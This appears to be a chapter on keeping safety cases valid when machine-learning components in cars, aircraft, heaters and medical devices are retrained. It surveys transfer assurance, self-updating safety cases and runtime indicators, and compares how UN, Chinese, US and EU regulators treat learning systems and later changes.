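Retraining can cast doubt on every test result from the old weights. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) write in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that current practice would require developers to repeat the whole AMLAS process each time a model is retrained. They propose repeating only the parts that the change affects. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers freeze most of a network's layers and train the rest on new data.

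Transfer assurance begins before deployment, when the developer builds the AMLAS safety case and derives monitors from its assumptions. For example, if a speech recogniser was trained only on adult voices, a monitor should detect when a child is speaking. When a monitor trips, or the developer wants to improve the model, people who understand the safety case judge what the change affects. They may decide to restrict the system's use instead of changing the model. Otherwise, the developer retrains the model, repeats the affected AMLAS activities and revises the monitors.

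Suppose the heater's manufacturer collects 2,000 recordings of second taps opening and retrains only the network's last layer. The safety requirements still apply, and the evidence that the old data had correct labels is still valid. The new recordings need the same checks as the old ones. The manufacturer has to rerun the tests on the new network, although statistical evidence from an older version can count for limited credit. A proof about the old network carries over only if the weights have changed very little.

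Retraining can change a network's behaviour even if one of its layers is frozen. In the small network used earlier to explain proofs, y = w1 × h1 + w2 × h2, and y had to stay at or below 1.5. If a developer freezes the first layer but retraining raises both output weights from 1 to 2, the largest possible output rises from 1 to 2, which is above the limit. So the case for reusing evidence is much stronger for requirements and data than for verification. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partly assuring models that learn incrementally.

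### Finding invalid evidence with a query

In a large argument, even finding the affected evidence takes time. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method from Fraunhofer and Siemens for storing evidence in a searchable database. Each piece of evidence is turned into a measurement or a logical formula and labeled with tags such as "braking distance". After a change, an engineer searches for the relevant tags, and the software recalculates the matching evidence.

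Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network for emergency braking. A safety case written for one factory may not hold in another with different corridors, speeds or vehicles. One of its claims is that braking for an object that isn't there harms only performance, because nothing will hit the vehicle from behind. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

if the gap behind is at least the following vehicle's braking distance, and the vehicle brakes for a nonexistent object, then the gap stays above zero while it brakes

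Suppose the vehicle moves to a factory where the others follow at 2.5 metres but need 4 metres to stop. A search for "braking distance" finds the formula, but in logic an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. The condition is false here because the gap is shorter than the braking distance, so the software would report the evidence as valid although the vehicles could collide. Cheng and colleagues say that they have simplified the formula substantially. A working version would need a separate check that the following vehicles leave enough room to stop.

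The method has three levels of repair. If all the evidence is still valid, the engineer updates the stored values. If some is invalid, the team tries to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. If the argument no longer fits the system, people may have to restructure it. Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype that shows invalid evidence in red. It depends on good tagging, because a search cannot find untagged evidence.

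### Safety cases that update themselves

With ENTRUST, the system produces some of the evidence itself during operation. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) divides ENTRUST into seven stages. In the first five, before deployment, engineers model the system, verify its managing system, prepare a safety argument with gaps, and then assemble and install the software. In the last two, which repeat during operation, the managing system checks the possible configurations, chooses one, and then fills the gaps in the argument with the results.

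One case study is an underwater vehicle with three sensors. It must take at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres while its sensors use no more than 120 joules. It can use seven combinations of sensors at 21 speeds, which gives 147 configurations. In one simulated scenario, the vehicle is using sensors 2 and 3 at 2.8 metres per second when sensor 3 slows from four measurements a second to one. If it kept this configuration, the vehicle would take only 13 accurate measurements every 10 metres. The managing system updates its model, calculates the results for all 147 configurations and switches to sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. If it cannot find an acceptable configuration within 2 seconds, the vehicle stops. The engineers verified that rule before deployment.

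The other case study is a currency trading system that chooses between two suppliers for each of six services, which gives 64 configurations. It skips a trade if it finds no acceptable configuration in time.

| | Underwater vehicle | Currency trading |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 147 | 64 |
| Verifying each general property of the managing system, before deployment | Under 12 minutes | Under 12 minutes |
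| Checking all configurations, in operation | Under 1.5 seconds | Under 2 seconds |

Calinescu and colleagues measured these times on a laptop. Computation time grows exponentially with the size of the system, so they consider this version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. They had not tried it in the real world.

Conditional safety certificates take less computation because most of the reasoning happens beforehand. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) describes them for machines from different manufacturers that connect in the field. Each certificate contains guarantees that hold only if other components meet certain demands. Some conditions also need runtime evidence, which is any check with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the temperature is within a limit.

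Schneider and colleagues' case study is a tractor that lets an attached machine control its speed and steering. There are too many combinations of tractors and machines to analyse in advance. A baler's certificate might guarantee safe automatic driving at 10 km/h if the tractor is guaranteed to stop within 1 second, but only at 4 km/h if the tractor needs 2 seconds. When a farmer connects the two, their computers compare the certificates and select the guarantee that applies. Experts check the argument behind each certificate by hand before issuing it. Schneider and colleagues warn that safe components do not automatically make a safe system, so the experts also have to look for dangers that arise only in combination.

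### Indicators that test the assumptions

ENTRUST and conditional certificates rely on assumptions that may become false in service. Safety performance indicators (SPIs) can test these assumptions by comparing measurements with thresholds. For example, an SPI can compare the cut-off's trip rate across all heaters with the assumed 0.1 trips per heater a year. *Practical Examples of a New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Cases* (Fenn, Nicholson and Hawkins, 2025) proposes marking the points where such operating evidence connects to the original argument, so that operators can concentrate on the parts relevant to them.

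*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* uses an SPI to adjust confidence in a network that detects traffic cones. A camera frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half the cones within range. Every ten frames, the software calculates:

- belief = good frames ÷ (all frames + 2)
- disbelief = violations ÷ (all frames + 2)

Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83. If three of the ten are violations, belief falls to 0.58 and disbelief is 0.25, with the remainder being uncertainty. The method then combines these figures with the existing confidence in the claim, so confidence rises slowly after good results and drops at once after a violation. The experiment took place in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. The developer of a real car would need another way to recognise a missed cone.

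A threshold can also hide a gradual loss of safety. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes an aircraft that uses a neural network to stay on the runway centreline, with a backup function that disengages the network when it goes wrong. In the paper's illustrative figures, the backup worked in 24 of 32 flight tests. Operators then let the network stay engaged for longer to keep traffic moving, and the backup fails to meet its original requirement in 4 of the next 10 taxi operations. The estimated chance of leaving the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, but the risk category is still "low". If the operators also delay emergency braking, the chance reaches 24 in 100,000, possibly before any aircraft has left the runway.

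Denney and Pai therefore track the ratio of the current risk to the approved risk as well as the risk category. They also set an SPI of at most 2 backup failures in 10 operations, which would have detected the first change. But a backup that still worked 75% of the time, as in the flight tests, would exceed that limit in about 47% of sets of 10 operations, so false alarms would be common.

### When an update renews a mistake

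Suppose the heater's manufacturer retrains the network every month and uses software to update the safety case. The acceptance tests include only gradual changes in flow. Each month the new network passes, and the software adds a new report. After a year the case contains twelve reports, but none covers what happens when somebody opens a second tap, and the network still overheats the water when they do. Because the case looks well maintained, an assessor may be less likely to question it.

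Supporters of automated updates can reply that people approve the argument's structure and the acceptance rules beforehand. ENTRUST only fills prepared gaps in that structure, so it cannot weaken the argument to accept a bad configuration. This protects only against errors that the update itself might introduce. Calinescu and colleagues assume that the requirements and the managed system are correct, so if a requirement is wrong, every new version of the argument will repeat the error.

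Monitoring the assumptions catches some of these errors, but *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes one that it would have missed. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements because its autopilot was responding to essentially random data. The unit that measures the aircraft's motion had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart procedure was based on the assumption that at most one would be faulty. Rushby explains that monitoring this assumption directly was not feasible because a system cannot always tell which components are faulty. A safety case that updated itself would have had no basis for marking it as false.

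The manufacturer can reduce the problem by recording, for each claim, the date when software last renewed the evidence and the date when a person last examined the reasoning. It can also test the update process by submitting a network with a known flaw, such as a slow response to second taps. If the process accepts that network, the acceptance rules need repair.

There is still little experience with such systems in service. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that work alongside people, reports that practical applications of self-updating safety cases "remain scarce". The cone detector's results, published in 2026, came from simulation. All About Industries, a trade publication, describes a Fraunhofer trial in Magdeburg in which robots adapt during their work after a simulation checks each change for risks. The trial shows that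 the approach can run on real robots, but it is too little evidence to estimate how often an automated check would approve a dangerous change.

A safety engineer can review each retrained release for a heater that receives a few a year, so removing the engineer would save little. An underwater vehicle on a mission, however, often cannot contact anyone and has to choose a configuration within seconds. The vehicle stops if it finds no acceptable configuration, but this rule does not protect it when its model wrongly shows that a configuration is acceptable.

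## What standards and regulators accept

Whether a manufacturer may carry out an update plan like the heater's depends on who must approve the product. Regulators of cars, aircraft, medical devices and machinery differ on whether they require a safety case, whether a component may learn in operation, and how they approve later changes. The documents that apply also differ in legal force. Manufacturers must obey laws, but they can depart from a voluntary standard such as ISO 26262 if they can convince the assessor another way. Drafts are not binding and may still change.

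### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules, adopted two sets of rules for self-driving cars at Level 3 and above. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain situations, such as on a motorway, but a person must take over when asked.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, and that these countries recognise one another's approvals. They are likely to include the EU's members, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has much the same technical content but serves as a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Each country in that group decides how much of it to put into national law.

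Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier expected date, about a month after the vote.

The regulation requires a safety case in which the manufacturer shows that the car drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human, using results from simulation, test tracks and public roads. An approval authority reviews the case. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, the set of processes it uses to manage safety from design to retirement. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events.

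The authority can run its own confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a proposal for the official guidance that would let assessors choose scenarios with the safety case's claims in mind, including scenarios at the edge of the operational domain or outside it. Similarly, an assessor of the heater could read the claim about sudden drops in flow and then open a second tap to test it.

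### Learned components and updates in cars

The UN rules do not depend on how a driving system works. CLEPA's *Shaping the standard* (2026), from the European association of automotive suppliers, calls them "strictly technology-neutral". This neutrality lets a manufacturer use a neural network without special permission, but it gives the assessor little guidance on what to ask about one. DfT's *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024), a presentation by the UK's transport department, had pointed out that several UN regulations already required a functional safety assessment, but that there was no UN framework for assessing AI in a safety-critical system.

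A UN working group is drafting a reference document on AI in vehicles. Its April 2026 risk catalogue has 23 entries, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They include untested situations and concept drift, in which the relationship a network learned stops holding. According to the draft document, regulators may also need to re-examine current rules on testing and updates.

For now, a car's safety systems do not learn on the road. According to an undated paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer has to verify, validate and have assessed again before installing it under UN Regulation No. 156. That regulation, already in force, requires an audited process for software updates. The manufacturer must check whether an update affects anything an authority has approved and, if it does, go back to the authority. A Type III car would rewrite its own network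 while driving, so it would be running software that nobody had assessed.

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an alternative to returning to the authority for every retrained network, which could be slow. According to GlobalAutoRegs, authorities would audit a manufacturer's "AI management system", covering its data, training, testing, change control and monitoring, and would not need to approve each model update again. Such an audit could show that a company follows its process without showing that the process tests for the right dangers. A company that never tests for sudden drops in flow, for example, would release the same flaw with every update.

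Earlier that month, Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems in the separate UN group that works on the automated driving rules. In these systems, one network does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. When a car using such a system crashes, investigators may be unable to reproduce the decision or find its cause. Japan suggested agreeing on the problems first and writing requirements later.

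### China, the United States and the EU's own rules

China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It covers Level 3 cars and Level 4 cars, which need no human fallback in their operational domain. New models must comply from 1 July 2027 and all models from 1 July 2028. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard requires simulation, field and road tests and safety assurance throughout the product's life, but excludes automated parking.

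According to UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a Chinese delegate told a UN meeting in January that China's national rule builds on the UN draft but is more detailed. For example, an assessor can directly test the requirement that a Level 3 car must be able to change lanes and stop at the roadside if the driver does not take over. The car may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

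Li Jun, an engineer at Tsinghua University, said in an interview that the Chinese, UN and American approaches are converging on the safety case (新闻眼, 2026, *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代*). Under the new approach, he said, a company has to explain why the car is safe in its operational domain, what data support this, what the argument assumes and what risk remains. A separate mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024, covers software updates.

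The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving as of May 2026. Its road safety agency, NHTSA, sought comments on the UN template in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) and is also revising its voluntary guidance. The new guidance may include a chapter on safety cases, and the comment period runs until July 2027. American developers can already follow UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products that is built around a safety case.

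The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set binding EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles ahead of the UN regulation, which lawmakers are expected to bring into the same approval system.

### Aviation: frozen networks only

Aircraft developers are waiting for a standard that two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been writing together since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. In August 2025 the two bodies planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments.

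SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a draft standard that covers only supervised learning from labelled examples, done before installation, and excludes online learning. The draft also excludes functions that need a design assurance level above C. Aviation guidance reserves those higher levels for failures worse than "major". Pai's taxi warning system, whose failure counts as minor, would be within these limits. NASA's adaptive F-15 controller would be excluded because it learns in flight, and probably also because of the damage a wrong command could do.

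The draft sets objectives for the development process, such as requirements on data quality and performance, but does not require a safety case. More objectives apply when a failure would have a more serious effect. The conventional safety assessment of the aircraft still comes first. Once a model is in service, the draft treats it as software that is "either correct and qualified" or not qualified at all, so a retrained model must be qualified again. A second issue is due to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans to publish a study in June 2027 of what reinforcement learning would require.

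EASA's approach, which it calls learning assurance, extends the usual sequence of design and then testing with steps for preparing data, training the model and verifying it. These steps resemble the middle stages of AMLAS. A two-year research project for the agency looked for ways to show that the data represent real operations, that the model works on new inputs, and that small disturbances do not disrupt it. EASA's proposed rules allow only models that developers retrain offline.

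The FAA has not proposed equivalent rules. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes learned AI from learning AI, but it describes the agency's plans and contains no requirements for developers. Until the regulators recognise a standard, each applicant has to agree a method with them for its own project.

### Medical devices: approving the changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes together with the original device. In December 2022 Congress gave it explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan for AI software have three parts:

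- **Description of modifications:** which changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner.
- **Modification protocol:** which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and how it will reach users.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination, and how the protocol controls the risks.

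A version that fails the protocol's tests may not be released under the plan. The device's intended use must also stay the same.

One early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software helps medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists to position the probe and capture usable images of the heart. The FDA later highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan for future versions. Such a plan could let the company improve the guidance with more training data, but not turn the software into a tool for diagnosing heart disease, because that is a different use.

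The FDA's guidance also allows for changes that software makes automatically, so the agency does not exclude online learning in principle. But a protocol that a machine can apply without a person is difficult to write. For the heater, "new weights, same layers, all tests passed" is a workable rule when an engineer reads the test report. If the heater tested itself, the FDA's reviewers would have to judge the acceptance check on which a Type III system depends.

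The FDA does not generally require a safety case, although its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps recommends one. A manufacturer normally submits risk analyses and test results, and the reviewers work out how these fit together.

### Machinery and other products in the EU

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent conformity assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and for machines with such systems built in.

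The regulation permits learning but restricts what learning may change. The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover hazards from the ways the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve, and set the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. In the terminology of the heater example, these requirements suit a Type I adaptation with fixed limits on the gains much better than a network that can rewrite itself without restriction.

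A household heater would mostly fall outside this regulation, which excludes domestic electrical appliances, but the same heater built into an industrial washing machine could fall within it. If the heater relied on its network to prevent overheating, the manufacturer would need the independent assessment. If an ordinary cut-off prevented overheating instead, the network would probably not count as a safety component, so the manufacturer has both a legal and a technical reason to choose the cut-off. The wording is less clear about a network that learned at the factory and is now frozen, since its behaviour no longer evolves.

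Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system requires a new conformity assessment. For a system that continues to learn after sale, however, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, described it in the technical documentation and included it in the first assessment. The Machinery Regulation similarly defines a substantial modification as one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates or increases a risk.

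Both laws therefore resemble the FDA's system. However, the FDA's guidance spells out what a plan should contain, while the EU laws leave most of that to the manufacturer, the assessor and future standards. Both EU laws require technical documentation and either a risk assessment or a risk management system. A manufacturer could build a safety case from these, though neither law requires one by name.

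The AI Act's original text applies the high-risk duties to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028 at the latest because the supporting standards were late. Cars and aircraft are largely exempt from these duties, since the Act leaves them to their own sectors' legislation.

### Where the voluntary standards stand

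ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI, and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, are both published, but neither is binding by itself.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is due to turn TR 5469's advice into requirements, is still in draft. In April 2026, Part 3 was a committee draft and needed another ballot before publication. A manufacturer can use the drafts to prepare, but should not claim compliance with TS 22440 in a safety case until the final text is published.

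These documents can gain legal weight later. In the EU, a product that follows a harmonised standard formally listed by the Commission is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A contract can also make a voluntary standard compulsory for a supplier.

The main regimes compare as follows:

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Safety case required? | Learning in operation? | Later changes |
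|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted by WP.29, not in force | Yes | Not in current practice | New version, assessed and installed under Regulation No. 156 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft voluntary standard | No, it sets process objectives | No | New model has to qualify again |
| EASA | Proposed rules | No, it asks for learning assurance | No | Offline retraining and controlled release |
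| FAA | Roadmap only | No general requirement | Research topic | Developer assures each version |
| FDA | Binding law, with an optional change plan | Not generally | Possible under an approved plan | No new application for changes within the plan |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | No, it requires a risk assessment | Yes, within fixed safety limits | New assessment for unplanned changes that add risk |
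| EU AI Act | Law, with product duties still to apply | No, it requires risk management and documentation | Yes | No new assessment for changes fixed in advance |

### Safety cases or pass-or-fail tests

The UN deliberately chose to use a safety case. In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise contrasts the approach with a single "bright-line performance metric".

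The main argument for this choice is that nobody can list in advance everything a car will meet. By the formula used earlier, passing 100 representative scenarios without a failure shows only that a car fails in fewer than about 3% of such scenarios. Publishing a test also encourages manufacturers to design for it. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen did this on purpose, but a developer who keeps retraining a network until it passes a known set of scenarios can accidentally create a similar, if milder, gap between test and road performance.

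Supporters of fixed tests can point to a safety case that failed badly. In 2006, the year after its safety case was completed, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that more than 40% of the hazards had been left open, and that people had treated the work as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe. A physical test would not necessarily have found the fault, but a failed test is harder to overlook than a gap in a long document.

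Fixed tests also treat every manufacturer alike, which matters when countries recognise one another's approvals. If one authority accepts weak arguments, the cars it approves can be sold in all the participating countries. The UN rules give authorities some room to differ. In a review that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the UK found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment, assessments with no matching requirement, and a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence". The European Commission has proposed harmonising the audits and defining reportable events by measurable criteria. The guidance it had earlier suggested for testing the fallback response dropped references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing that number, which would leave assessors to decide how many users are enough.

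Measurements taken in service could give safety cases some of the objectivity of a test. The Commission presented research on two indicators, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision, using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When each indicator was used to distinguish a crash from a stretch of normal driving, distance was correct about 88% of the time and time left about 83%. However, the records come from human drivers, and an automated car may crash in ways that neither indicator would predict.

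Volkswagen shows that a company can cheat a test, and the Nimrod shows that a company can write a poor safety case. But nobody has compared the two approaches directly by putting similar products through both and counting the accidents.

The choice also depends on how wide the operational domain is. For automated valet parking, where cars move very slowly in a limited area, the European Commission added validation through selected scenarios before allowing approvals in unlimited numbers. The heater is simpler still. A good pass-or-fail test is that opening a second tap at full power must not push the outflow above 90 °C for more than 2 seconds, and the manufacturer can easily repeat it for every retrained release. A list of such tests is a sensible minimum for updates. The manufacturer then has to explain in the safety case why the list is long enough, and which changes to the heater or its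 surroundings would make it too short.
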